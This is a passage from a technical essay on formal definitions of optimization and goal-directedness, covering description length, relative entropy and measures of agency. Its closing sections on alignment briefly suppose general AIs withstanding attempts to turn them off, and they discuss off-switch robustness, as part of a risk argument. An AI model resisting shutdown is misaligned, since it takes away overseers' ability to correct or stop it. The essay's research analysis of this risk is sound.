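$$Q(x) = \frac{2^{\alpha u(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y 2^{\alpha u(y)}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The code for $x$ then has length $\log_2 Z - \alpha u(x)$. If an action leads to the distribution $P$ over outcomes, the average length is

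$$\sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{1}{Q(x)} = \log_2 Z - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_P[u]$$

Since $Z$ and $\alpha$ don't depend on the action, the action with the highest expected utility also gives the world the shortest expected description in this fixed code. Conversely, any model that gives every outcome a positive probability defines a utility function, $u(x) = \log_2 Q(x)$.

Wentworth borrows Flint's house as an illustration. A simple version has three outcomes, with $\alpha = 1$.

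| Outcome | Utility | Probability under $Q$ | Code length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| finished house | 2 | 4/7 | 0.81 |
| half-built house | 1 | 2/7 | 1.81 |
| pile of bricks | 0 | 1/7 | 2.81 |

If the crew rests, the bricks stay in a pile and the description takes 2.81 bits. If the crew works, finishing the house 80% of the time and getting halfway otherwise, the description averages 1.01 bits. The reduction of 1.8 bits equals the gain in expected utility. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) considers this method, which is Wentworth's. Under it, doubling the utilities doubles the bits.

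Wentworth's definition of optimizing is close to Flint's. An optimizer replaces a setting $\theta$ with one that shortens the average description, unless $\theta$ is already the best available. It has to do this from many values of $\theta$. But $\theta$ can also be a quantity that changes over time, with the description getting shorter at each step. We then don't need to identify a separate part that does the optimizing, though we still have to supply the model $Q$.

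The formula also requires $Z$ to be finite, but $Z$ is infinite if utility is the number of paperclips and that number has no limit. In a reply to a reader, Wentworth solves this by capping the number at $N$ and then raising the cap. A world with $n$ paperclips takes about $N + 1 - n$ bits to encode. Every code length grows with $N$, but one more paperclip always shortens the code by one bit, and choosing between actions requires only the differences in code length.

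### Relative entropy

The average code length is the sum of two parts:

$$\sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{1}{Q(x)} = \underbrace{\sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{1}{P(x)}}_{H(P)} + \underbrace{\sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}}_{D(P \,\|\, Q)}$$

The entropy $H(P)$ is the average code length under the best code for $P$. The relative entropy $D(P \,\|\, Q)$, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed when outcomes follow $P$ but are encoded with the best code for $Q$. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. For the working crew, the two parts are 0.72 and 0.29 bits.

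The order of the distributions matters. $D(Q \,\|\, P)$ is infinite here, because $Q$ gives the pile of bricks a probability of 1/7 and $P$ gives it zero. Lang noticed that Wentworth's post puts the distributions in the wrong order.

Wentworth reads the sum as two aims, making the world more predictable and making it resemble $Q$. Neither is enough by itself. A pile of bricks that nobody touches is perfectly predictable, but it has the longest description of the three outcomes. A crew with complete control would finish the house every time instead of imitating $Q$, under which the house is unfinished three times in seven. Finishing it every time gives a description length of 0.81 bits, whereas imitating $Q$ exactly gives an average of 1.38 bits. One reader of Wentworth's post concluded that with enough control, only the entropy term matters and the two terms don't need to be balanced. Wentworth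 replied that the other term still determines which outcome the agent picks.

Making the world resemble $Q$ is the whole aim only if the entropy cannot change. Wentworth shows how to keep the entropy fixed by enlarging the description. Suppose an action decides whether a coin or a die sets the outcome. A description of the outcome alone has an entropy of 1 bit with the coin and 2.58 bits with the die. If the coin is always flipped, the die is always rolled, and the description records both results, its entropy is 3.58 bits whichever one the action selects. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics and Three Types of Optimization* notes that thermodynamics likewise prevents an optimizer from reducing the total entropy.

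Wentworth suspected that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had already found the equivalence. MacDermott confirmed that a quantity in Friston's theory of action and perception contains the same average code length, along with a term for the information an agent expects to gain.

### Why the bits can only decrease

In 2022, Wentworth used relative entropy to measure optimization at a distance. The optimizer's direct outputs are the first layer, and each later layer depends on the one before. The bits of optimization at a layer are the relative entropy of its actual distribution with respect to the distribution it would have had without the optimizer. Wentworth proved that this number cannot rise from one layer to the next.

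Let $X$ be one layer and $Y$ the next. Let $p$ stand for probabilities with the optimizer and $r$ for the reference distribution without it. The channel between the layers, $k(y \mid x)$, gives the probability of $y$ once $x$ has happened, and it is the same in both cases. The relative entropy of the two layers taken together is therefore

$$D(p_{XY} \,\|\, r_{XY}) = \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,k(y \mid x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)\,k(y \mid x)}{r(x)\,k(y \mid x)} = D(p_X \,\|\, r_X)$$

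because $k$ cancels. One can also take $Y$ first and then $X$ given $Y$, which splits the same quantity differently:

$$D(p_{XY} \,\|\, r_{XY}) = D(p_Y \,\|\, r_Y) + \sum_y p(y)\, D(p_{X \mid y} \,\|\, r_{X \mid y})$$

Relative entropy is never negative, so the last sum is at least zero. Hence

$$D(p_Y \,\|\, r_Y) \le D(p_X \,\|\, r_X)$$

Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality.

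Suppose an optimizer always sets a bit to 1, and without it the bit would be a fair coin toss. Each channel flips the bit 10% of the time.

| Layer | Chance of a 1 with the optimizer | Chance without it | Bits of optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct output | 100% | 50% | 1 |
| after one channel | 90% | 50% | 0.53 |
| after two channels | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |

These are the same values as for the shape in the game of Telephone. Mutual information is an average of relative entropies, and by symmetry the two shapes contribute equally to it. But the Telephone Theorem describes what survives in the limit, and this bound applies to every step.

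Lang recognized the result as a form of the second law of thermodynamics that appears in a standard textbook. If the reference distribution is uniform over $N$ states at every layer, the bits of optimization equal $\log_2 N - H(p)$, so they can fall only if the entropy $H(p)$ rises.

The bound also limits what an optimizer can bring about. If an event had probability $q$ by default and the optimizer makes it certain, the optimizer's direct outputs must carry at least $\log_2 \frac{1}{q}$ bits. One reader imagined an online game that accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs per second, so a player can enter 36 million bits in an hour. If random inputs are the default, the player can guarantee an event in that hour, such as every character in the game dying at once, only if the event already had a probability of at least $2^{-36{,}000{,}000}$.

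A small number of bits can still have enormous effects. Another reader imagined sending a few lines of code to a remote server, where the code starts a superintelligent AI that remakes the world. If the code is 700 bits long and the default is random bits, the sender applies at most 700 bits of optimization to the distant future. Wentworth accepted this but pointed out that choosing a particular target for the AI would take more bits.

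### When relative entropy counts halvings

Wentworth's basic example is a marble that is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots in a box. Someone turns the box on its side and shakes it, and the marble ends up in one of the 4 slots at the bottom, again with equal probability. The relative entropy is

$$\sum_{4\ \text{slots}} \frac14 \log_2 \frac{1/4}{1/16} = \log_2 \frac{16}{4} = 2 \text{ bits}$$

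This agrees with the score in *Measuring Optimization Power* if the four bottom slots rank equally and above the rest, because two halvings take 16 slots to 4. For any uniform reference over $N$ states and any uniform target subset of $K$, both methods give $\log_2 \frac{N}{K}$. (The reference doesn't strictly have to be uniform, as long as the optimizer keeps the relative probabilities inside the target set unchanged.)

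The two measures can disagree outside this case. If the marble always lands in the same bottom slot, the relative entropy rises to 4 bits, but Yudkowsky's score stays at 2 because the other three slots would have been just as good. If the marble always lands among the four equally ranked worst slots, Yudkowsky's score is zero, but the relative entropy is 2 bits because it measures departure from the default in any direction.

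The departure needn't narrow the distribution either. In Lang's example, a bell curve moves far to one side without changing its width. A shift of ten standard deviations gives about 72 bits, though the outcome is exactly as uncertain as before. Lang preferred a uniform reference, which turns the measure into a reduction in entropy. But a uniform reference may be very different from what would have happened without the optimizer.

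The number of bits doesn't measure effort either. A reader of *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* imagined ten heavy rocks and a wall with 100 cubbyholes in ten rows. Putting all the rocks in the top row narrows their arrangement by about 44 bits. Putting them in the bottom row narrows it by the same amount but takes much less lifting. Wentworth replied that the lifter could have used the extra energy for other goals, so a description that covers only the rocks leaves out the energy used to lift them.

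### What the optimizer would have done by default

One reader asked what the output of an optimizer is when there is no optimizer. For the marble, Wentworth uses its distribution before anyone turns the box, but nothing in the example determines how the box would otherwise have been handled. The online game is harder because if a player walks away from the keyboard, the game receives no key presses rather than random ones.

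If the default is that no keys are pressed, with certainty, then a single key press has infinite relative entropy, because the default gives it probability zero. The bound is still true, but it rules nothing out. If the default is random inputs, a player who walks away has produced one exact sequence of 36 million zeros and therefore scores 36 million bits for doing nothing. The reader also found the bound trivial in this case, because if every sequence of inputs already had probability $q$ under the default, whatever the chosen sequence causes had at least probability $q$.

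Intermediate defaults give finite answers, but the answers vary greatly. If each input has a one in a thousand probability of being a press, the absent player scores about 52,000 bits and someone who holds down every key scores about 359 million. Another reader suggested modeling the habits of an ordinary player who isn't optimizing, which seems sensible but requires deciding which players fit that description. For a trained neural network, Wentworth suggests comparing its outputs with those of a randomly initialized network, and for a program that searches, with the first outputs it tries. He considered where the reference distribution comes from to be outside the scope of his theorem, and agreed with a comparison to the unexplained probabilities in statistical mechanics.

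### The same channel with and without the optimizer

The proof cancels $k$, so it fails if the optimizer's presence changes how one layer affects the next. Other optimizers along the way don't cause this problem by themselves. If somebody downstream turns every coin heads up, the coins end up heads with or without the first optimizer, so its contribution is zero. Wentworth intended this, because he wanted to measure what one optimizer adds rather than all the optimization around it.

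Lang worried about actions that change another agent's inner workings. The rule stays the same only if the description includes whatever the action changes, as with the step size in the square-root program.

The layers also have to be in causal order. Suppose $B$ is an exact copy of the optimizer's bit, and $C$ is a copy of $B$ with a 10% error rate. In the order $B$, $C$, the bits of optimization fall from 1 to 0.53, but if $C$ were listed first, they would rise from 0.53 to 1. Lang raised this concern because some arrows in Wentworth's diagram point backwards.

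### What an observation is worth

Feedback can also make the bits rise. If the optimizer checks its bit after the first noisy channel and corrects any error, the sequence goes from 1 to 0.53 and back to 1. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the channel now includes a correction that would be absent without the optimizer. But the simple bound therefore doesn't cover many of Flint's best examples, such as a crew that replaces a missing wall the next day.

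An observation can matter even when the output looks completely random. Suppose a hall light has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. Someone upstairs sets their switch by tossing a coin. A person downstairs sees the upstairs switch and always matches it, so the light stays off. Without this person, a second coin toss would set the downstairs switch.

The downstairs switch is up half the time whether or not the person matches the two switches, so on its own it carries 0 bits of optimization. The light carries 1 bit, because it is always off instead of off half the time. This appears to violate the bound because the first layer includes only one of the switches. The two switches have four equally likely combinations by default and only two when the person matches them, so together they carry 1 bit, which lies in how the output relates to the observation.

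In 2023, Wentworth asked how much optimization an observation can add, using a new measure that doesn't require a default output. The system receives a random goal $G$ and an observation $O$ that is independent of $G$, then chooses an action $A$. The action and the observation both affect an outcome $Y$. The amount of optimization, in bits, is the largest possible value of $I(G;Y)$, which is how much someone could learn about the goal from the outcome. In the hall light example, the goal is "on" or "off". A person achieves 1 bit if they can see the upstairs switch and 0 bits if they can't.

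Wentworth conjectured that observing $N$ bits adds at most $N$ bits of optimization. He soon found a counterexample, with help from a reader's suggestions. In it, a channel transmits a million-bit message only if the sender also supplies a random 50-bit password. A sender who doesn't know the password guesses it with probability $2^{-50}$ and so achieves about a billionth of a bit on average, while a sender who has observed those 50 bits achieves a million.

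Observing a single bit can roughly double a system's influence over the outcome. Suppose an action is a 1,000-digit binary number, which becomes the outcome if its last digit matches a coin toss. Otherwise the outcome is 0. A system that can see the coin controls the other 999 digits every time, while one that can't see it matches the coin only half the time and achieves about 500 bits.

Wentworth expected that doubling was about the limit, and a short argument supports him. Let $C$ be the bits a system can achieve without seeing a fair coin toss, and $C'$ the bits it can achieve after seeing it. Without seeing the coin, the system can assume whichever result would let it do better and act accordingly. It is right half the time, which preserves at least half of $C'$, and not knowing whether it was right costs an observer of the outcome at most 1 bit. So $C \ge \frac{C'}{2} - 1$, or

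$$C' \le 2C + 2$$

The added 2 is an allowance for cases like the hall light, where $C$ is zero and doubling it would give nothing.

*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) describes the gain as "arbitrarily many" bits. This is compatible with the limit, because a longer message behind the same lock increases both $C$ and $C'$. The post compares the password to a safe's combination or a bank account login, where a little knowledge has large effects because of how the world is already set up. One reader argued that a switch between two futures gives its user only 1 bit, since most of the optimization went into building the switch.

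### Many decisions with different information

The person downstairs sees everything relevant before acting, but Wentworth's *Distributed Decisions* considers groups whose members see different things. Two friends want to watch a particular film, and both check the same streaming service because neither knows the other has looked. One person who forgot and checked twice would be wasting time, but the friends may save time by not waiting for each other's messages.

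They can still maximize one expected utility. If $y$ is what one friend knows and $x$ is the final outcome, the shared objective is

$$\mathbb{E}[u] = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,u(x)$$

A choice made after learning $y$ affects only the terms with that value of $y$. Dividing those terms by $P(y)$ doesn't change which choice is best, so each friend should maximize $\mathbb{E}[u \mid y]$, taking into account what the other is likely to do. The description-length equivalence therefore applies to the group, even though no member has all the group's information.

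Measuring the members of a group separately can miss their coordination. Suppose 100 antennas each have eight possible timings, and all use the same timing, chosen at random. Each antenna's timing is random when considered alone, so it scores 0 bits. The shared timing has 3 bits of entropy, while 100 independent random timings have 300, so the whole array scores $300 - 3 = 297$ bits compared with independent timings. Wentworth had suggested independent outputs as one possible reference distribution, and with this reference the measure counts only coordination.

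*Distributed Decisions* also proposes that the summaries passing between distant decision-makers are what people call resources, such as money or finished goods. For this to work, more of a resource must always be better, and the amounts from separate decisions must add up. Lang objected that people use resources up, whereas abstract summaries are supposed to last. He then considered a purchase, which leaves the buyer with less money but the seller with more. Wentworth shared most of his doubts and thought a resource probably also has to be something a decision-maker can control or own.

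## Whether convergence amounts to goal-directedness

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint claims that the set of optimizing systems is larger than the set of goal-directed agents but smaller than the set of all AI systems. His examples are a neural network that recognizes faces, which is AI but doesn't optimize in his sense; a tree, which optimizes but isn't an agent; and a robot that moves a ball to a chosen place, which is a goal-directed agent.

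Flint's comparison of optimizing systems with AI systems fails on his own example, because a tree isn't an AI system. He also claims that every goal-directed agent is an optimizing system and that some optimizing systems aren't agents. Taken literally, the first of these claims confuses a part with a whole, since "optimizing system" describes the robot, the ball and the ground together. Flint presumably means that an agent and its surroundings form an optimizing system whose target set is the agent's goal.

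### Agents that miss their goals

Suppose a robot carries cans to a bin that it believes is 10 meters down a corridor, but somebody has moved the bin to 20 meters. Wherever the robot starts, and however people push it around, the cans end up on the floor at 10 meters, so the system converges on a state that isn't the robot's goal. If the robot's map has left and right swapped, the system may not converge. Each time the robot tries to halve its distance from the bin, it moves half that distance in the wrong direction, so a distance of 2 meters becomes 3, then 4.5, then 6.75, until the robot runs into a wall.

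In a hostile environment, a system can converge on the outcome that an agent within it is trying to prevent. A weak chess player chooses every move in order to win, but against a much stronger opponent she loses from almost any ordinary position, even if a pawn or two is moved. The two players and the board form an optimizing system whose target set is the positions in which she has lost.

A goal can also change too quickly to be reached. A traveler stands halfway between two towns that are 20 kilometers apart, walks at 5 kilometers per hour, and changes her mind every hour about which town to visit. She walks 5 kilometers toward one town, returns to her starting point, and sets off again. She has a goal at every moment but never reaches either town. Including her current goal in the description of the state doesn't make the system converge, because the larger state also cycles.

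Dovetail's *Defining agents* makes the more cautious claim that successful agents are optimizers. If a successful agent also keeps its goal for long enough, and the goal has an end state, Flint's claim becomes true almost by definition. But the losing chess player still seems goal-directed. One could explain this by saying that she would have won against a weaker opponent, but imagining her in a different game requires separating her from her environment.

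### The tree as a possible agent

Flint's claim that some optimizing systems aren't agents would hold even without the tree, because a ball in a valley and a metal bar with one hot end are also optimizing systems that aren't agents. Dovetail makes the same distinction and says that agents, unlike a ball, are "trying" to make the relevant changes.

The tree is a harder case. Flint thinks people look for a central mind with intentions because they imagine their own minds that way. Wentworth, the reader who argued that the whole tree might be an agent, suggested that it must model its surroundings to some extent, since it drops its leaves as if it had predicted the change of season.

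Kosoy wanted an example of an optimizing AI system that isn't an agent, and pointed out that Flint had offered only trees. The square-root program might count, but it is hardly the kind of system she had in mind. She agrees that systems nobody designed as agents can be dangerous, but she thinks this is because agency can arise in them anyway, not because there is a class of powerful optimizers that aren't agents.

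### Steering a world one doesn't know

Kosoy describes agency as optimization plus learning. She argues that an agent can steer any universe in a whole class towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Reinforcement learning theory assumes this, and Dovetail similarly argues that a reliable agent must use its observations to determine which environment it is in.

A slot machine with two levers can show what learning adds. One lever always pays and the other never does, and the player doesn't know which is which. The table gives the number of wins in 100 pulls.

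| Player | Wins if the left lever pays | Wins if the right lever pays |
|---|---|---|
| always pulls left | 100 | 0 |
| always pulls right | 0 | 100 |
| starts on the left, repeats after a win and switches after a loss | 100 | 99 |

Someone who watched only machines whose left lever pays could not tell the learner from the player who always pulls left, because the two would act differently only at the other kind of machine.

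A defender of Flint could answer that a wide enough basin already covers many worlds. If the state includes both the machine and the player, there are six starting states, and four of them lead to a player who keeps pulling the paying lever. The player is the learner in two of those four, so learning makes the basin wider.

But the other two come from pairing each fixed player with the right machine. A basin made of those two states also covers both machines and is exactly as large as the learner's. To see that the learner copes with both machines while each fixed player just happens to be well matched, we have to keep the same player and vary the machine. We do this by reading across a row of the table, which has rows only because we already divided the state into a player and a machine.

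Flint could appeal to perturbations instead. If somebody swaps the levers' payoffs after 50 pulls, the learner loses one pull and recovers, while a fixed player who had been winning loses every remaining pull. This difference in robustness seems to need no agent, but it depends on what counts as a single change. One could also describe the state by which lever pays and whether the player's lever matches it. Changing the paying lever while keeping the match the same replaces both the machine and the player, so the fixed players now look robust too.

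A similar problem came up when one of Flint's readers proposed a definition of generality. Under this definition, an object solves a task if adding it to the task's environment makes the whole an optimizing system, and an object is more general if it can solve more varied tasks. Flint liked the idea but noticed that a robot needs different coordinates in its memory for each place it might put a vase. Strictly speaking, each task then gets a different object, like the fixed players at their matching machines.

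Learning therefore requires separating the agent from its environment, although, as with the masks in the Game of Life, it is enough to do this once, at the start. Kosoy suggests that the whole problem of embedded agency may be how to define learning without an unphysical division between agent and world, and she doesn't think Flint's concept helps much with that problem.

A system can also succeed in many worlds without learning. A ball rolls to the lowest point of any smooth valley with a single dip, wherever the dip is, but if there are two dips it may settle in the higher one. Whether steering a class of worlds requires learning depends on how varied the class is.

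### Defining optimization by computation

Ngo prefers to define optimization by the computation a system performs rather than by outcomes. As a first attempt, he suggests that an agent is an optimizer if it uses abstractions to plan towards some goal.

Ngo argues that switching off a powerful AI takes only a tiny physical perturbation, yet it stops a strongly optimizing system from optimizing at all. A measure of robustness that treats this like any other tiny perturbation will make the AI look weak. He thinks that measuring perturbations in an interesting way requires knowing beforehand which subsystem does the optimizing.

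Ngo's definition sensibly counts the losing chess player and the robot with the wrong map as goal-directed, because both plan even though they miss their goals. It excludes the ball, which doesn't plan. But it also excludes evolution, which produces well-adapted organisms without planning. Ngo recognized this and expected to have to broaden the definition. He considered the vagueness of words like "planning" an acceptable drawback.

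A system can also plan without steering anything. Flint pointed out in the discussion of *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) that he could run an approximation of AIXI on his computer, connect it to sensors and motors, and see nothing interesting happen, because the program would be too slow. Similarly, a thermostat's calculation controls a room's temperature only if the result reaches the heater. Ngo's definition therefore needs a boundary around the computation, and it also needs a condition on outcomes to identify systems that change the world.

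### Does agent-like behavior require agent-like structure?

Whether goal-directedness is defined by outcomes or by computation would matter less if only planners could reliably produce the outcomes. In 2019, Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. He wasn't sure what either phrase should mean, and hoped that trying to make the claim true would help settle their meanings.

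In a 2022 post, Wentworth asks more specifically whether a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small part of their state space is very likely to contain a world model and a search process. The search process must accept a wide range of goals and return a plan for each, and it must exchange almost no other information with the rest of the system. The world model must be a similarly separate part that takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. It isn't enough to show that the system behaves as if it had these parts. Thomas Kwa had offered $5,000 for a proof, or for a disproof together with a proof of a weaker claim.

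The obvious counterexample is a giant lookup table, which lists an action for every possible history of observations. A table for the slot machine needs an entry for every sequence of wins and losses that could come before each pull. For 100 pulls, this gives

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{99} = 2^{100} - 1 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$$

entries. The table could play as well as any agent without modeling or searching for anything. Garrabrant replied that somebody might need an agent to compute the entries in the first place. His longer conjecture therefore allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program's causal history, or in whatever process brought the program to someone's attention.

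*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) tries to exclude the table more directly. One method is to limit the length of a policy's description, which rules out anything with $10^{30}$ entries. Another is to test policies in more environments, or for longer, than a given table covers, since a table built for 100 pulls has no entry for the 101st.

Altair's aim is a guarantee of the following kind. Let $\pi$ be a policy with a description of at most $\ell$ bits, which after $t$ steps falls short of ideal performance by at most $\varepsilon$. If $A(\pi)$ measures how much agent structure it has, one would like to find a function $g$ with

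$$A(\pi) \ge g(t, \varepsilon, \ell)$$

that rises towards the value for an ideal agent as $t$ grows and $\varepsilon$ and $\ell$ shrink. The limit $\ell$ can't shrink too far, because a very short program can't perform well in any varied set of environments, and an agent has to fit within the limit too.

Excluding lookup tables still leaves some systems that aren't agents. The learner that succeeds at the slot machine follows a rule that fits in one sentence, and it has no obvious world model or search. Altair gives the example of a maze without loops, which a policy can always solve by keeping to the left wall. The environments therefore have to be varied enough that such simple rules fail, and nobody has yet specified how much variety that requires.

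Flint offered several possible counterexamples to Wentworth's version. A virus can make a whole population cough, and a computer programmed to attack others after 24 hours can take over much of the internet without any planning of its own. One reader replied that neither is robust, because people develop immunity and programmers fix the vulnerability. Evolution is harder to dismiss as a counterexample. In Flint's example, a central computer builds more copies each day of the robots that collected the most resources the day before. If the computer also learns to predict how new designs will perform and searches for the best one, it clearly has a world model and a planning process, but Flint presents these as a way to speed up a system that was already optimizing without them.

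Flint also describes a planner without a separate world model. It starts with some plan and repeatedly samples several possible models. It scores each model by how well it fits the evidence, then adjusts the plan to do better in the sampled models, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Flint argues that the plan converges to the one that an agent with explicit beliefs would choose, although this usually takes more computation. The computer's memory never contains the planner's overall picture of the world. The routine that scores the models is still a recognizable piece of code, but Flint suspects one could entangle the parts further. If he is right, anyone claiming that good agents must have separate parts would probably have to argue from efficiency.

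Defining the parts too broadly can also make the theorem nearly trivial. One of Garrabrant's readers observed that if a "world model" is anything that carries information about the world, and "search" is any process that yields information about outcomes, then a system that reaches a specific outcome will almost certainly have both. Garrabrant wanted his notion of architecture to be broad enough to include evolution, so he could not avoid this problem by adopting Ngo's narrower idea of planning.

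Altair's team found neither a theorem nor a precise conjecture in its 2024 project, and Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* calls the claim a "pre-formal conjecture". Both main versions start by assuming a division. Wentworth marks off part of a causal graph as the system, while Altair splits the state space into a policy and an environment that exchange actions and observations. Altair says explicitly that this isn't an embedded setting.

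### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's approach doesn't require a system to have a particular internal structure. As *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) summarizes it, an observer takes the physical stance by predicting a system from the laws that govern its parts, and the intentional stance by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The intentional stance is justified when it improves the observer's predictions. The system needs no fixed channel for inputs and outputs, but the observer must first pick out something to treat as the agent.

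MacDermott and colleagues turned the idea into a number. In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a passage with cheese at the left or right end. The measure asks how well one can predict the mouse's choice by assuming that it wants the cheese. For a single choice $d$ among $n$ options in situation $s$, the assumed policy is

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}$$

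where $U$ is the utility and $\beta$ sets how reliably the mouse picks the better option. The score is the predictive gain over a uniform guess, using the best value of $\beta$:

$$\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log_2 \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log_2 \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

A mouse that goes to the cheese every time scores 1 bit, one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because $\beta$ can be negative.

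A ball can score as highly as the mouse. Suppose the ball starts to the left or right of the lowest point with equal probability, and someone treats the direction it rolls as its decision. The hypothesis that it wants to reach the bottom predicts its direction perfectly, so it scores 1 bit. Dennett could reply that the direction can be predicted just as well from gravity, so the intentional stance adds nothing. The score doesn't reflect this because it compares the hypothesis with random choice, not with a physical explanation. MacDermott and colleagues mention an earlier method by Orseau and others that comes closer to Dennett's comparison, since it estimates the probability that a system is an agent rather than "just a device".

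Even so, MacDermott's measure distinguishes some cases that Flint's definition treats alike. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. By Flint's definition, the mouse and the black hole form an optimizing system. Rajcic and Søgaard object that random behavior can't be told from optimal behavior here, and they doubt that the measure always handles such cases well. But if every choice has the same expected utility, $\pi_\beta$ is uniform for every $\beta$, so the score is zero even though the system converges on an outcome, because the mouse's decisions don't affect that outcome.

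The measure also bears on Wentworth's proposal to look for goals at a distance. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a set of variables $S$ screens off a decision from a more distant target $T$, the decision is at least as goal-directed towards $S$ as towards $T$. For example, if an agent with a goal for next week can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. An observer can therefore find evidence of the goal without looking as far ahead as next week.

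Before calculating anything, however, an observer has to choose which variables are decisions and which are targets. Almost any choice can look purposeful if the target is close enough. For example, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions if the class of possible utility functions is broad enough. In an experiment on a small grid, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the enlarged goal fell as it became easier to reach, but the score for the best-fitting goal stayed higher because the program headed for the nearest goal squares, as if those were its only goal.

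Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that scores meant to measure it show only how well a formal model fits a system. One reason is that a goal can always be stated more finely. For example, wanting to win a tennis match can be narrowed to wanting to win it by a certain margin. They see the same difficulty in attempts to detect goals from a neural network's activations. Their example of two mice that watch each other and compete for cheese raises a different problem. A model that treats one mouse as the agent and the other as part of a random environment leaves out that each is responding to the other.

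### Goals that anything can have

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, accept that the stance is optional and ask which descriptions it permits. They fix a set of sensor values and a set of actions, and assume an observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The observer then imagines a world that takes the actions and returns sensor values, along with a success signal that the system can't see. If the system's behavior maximizes the probability of at least one success in that world, the observer may describe the system as believing it is there and wanting to succeed.

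The imagined world doesn't have to be the real one, so this approach can handle the robot with the outdated map, which acts optimally for a corridor with a bin at 10 meters. The attributed beliefs can also change sensibly as the robot acts. If its policy was optimal for an imagined world before a step, the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that world. The update assumes that the robot hasn't succeeded yet. This is harmless even if it has, because nothing it does afterwards can affect whether it succeeds at least once.

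The drawback is that every system has some such description. For instance, if success is impossible whatever a system does, all behavior is equally good. McGregor and colleagues report the stronger result that some description picks out a system uniquely exactly when the system is deterministic. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) gives the formal details.

Even a rock qualifies if we suppose it could stay or move at each step. In one possible world, the rock has a 1/2 chance of success after each step, provided it has never moved. A rock that stays put forever succeeds with probability 1. One that moves at the third step has had only two chances, so it succeeds with probability 3/4. Staying put forever is therefore the only optimal behavior, and one may say that the rock has the goal of staying where it is. The fixed sets of inputs and actions form a boundary, but they don't distinguish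 agents from other things. Biehl and Virgo also require a system with inputs, but their test is whether its internal states can consistently represent beliefs that lead to optimal actions.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel et al., 2025) argues more generally that agency can be measured only relative to a frame of reference. On this view, the boundary between a system and its surroundings is part of the frame, so different observers can draw it differently. Flint's definition also depends on a frame, since whether a billiard table or a satellite qualifies depends on the chosen variables and target set. But his definition doesn't require anyone to specify which variables are actions. It can therefore describe the tree without settling whether the tree is an agent, but for the same reason it can't distinguish a mouse that finds cheese from one that falls into a black hole.

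## Which alignment distinctions survive

Most of the terms alignment researchers use for the ways an AI system can go wrong presuppose an agent with a goal. Soon after Flint published *The ground of optimization*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah tried to restate the field's main terms and arguments using Flint's definition. Some were easy, but for others he wrote only question marks.

### Tasks and the argument for risk

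Shah defines an object's generality by the variety of tasks it can solve, a definition Flint liked. A task consists of an environment and a target set, and an object solves it by making itself and the environment together an optimizing system for that set. Shah has in mind interesting tasks such as building a chair, rather than moving air molecules into one particular arrangement. An object performs better if the combined system reaches the target set faster or withstands more perturbations. An "optimizing AI" is a program that solves at least one interesting task, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an optimizing AI at least as general as humans.

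Shah's argument for AI risk is that as optimizing AIs become more general, people will apply them to more of the tasks that are worth money, and the AIs will withstand more perturbations, possibly including attempts to turn them off. Some may therefore push the world strongly towards a target that nobody wanted. Shah expects this to be bad because human values are fragile, meaning that pursuing a target that omits a small part of them can lose most of what people care about.

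This argument doesn't involve what the AI wants or believes. But it requires a boundary between an object and its environment, because nobody can add one to the other without first separating them.

### Bookkeeping software and its user

Shah noticed that his definition of an optimizing AI is too broad. An accounting program and its user together form a system that optimizes for correct accounts, and a video game and its player form one that optimizes for winning the game.

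Suppose a family's budget contains 16 wrong entries. A parent can't spot them by eye but corrects whatever a budgeting program flags. On each pass the program flags three quarters of the remaining errors, so the number falls from 16 to 4 and then to 1. Without the program it would stay at 16, so adding the program turns the household into an optimizing system. Although the program only prints warnings, it is an optimizing AI by Shah's definition.

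Shah suggested that one might fix this by requiring the system to be robust to perturbations in any human behavior. If the parent goes on vacation, the errors stay where they are, so the budgeting program no longer counts. But "any" is too strong, because people sometimes switch machines off. A household robot that stops when someone tells it to isn't robust to that behavior, so it wouldn't count as an optimizing AI however capable it was. To include it, someone would have to list the human behaviors that matter.

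### The off switch

Ngo used the example of a powerful AI's off switch to argue that nobody can usefully measure the size of a perturbation without knowing which part of the system is optimizing. Pressing a button with a force of 2 newtons over 2 millimeters takes 4 millijoules. Lifting a 1 kg vase by a meter takes 9.8 joules, about 2,500 times as much. Measured by energy, a robot that recovers when someone moves the vase but not when someone presses its off switch withstands the larger perturbation and fails under the smaller one.

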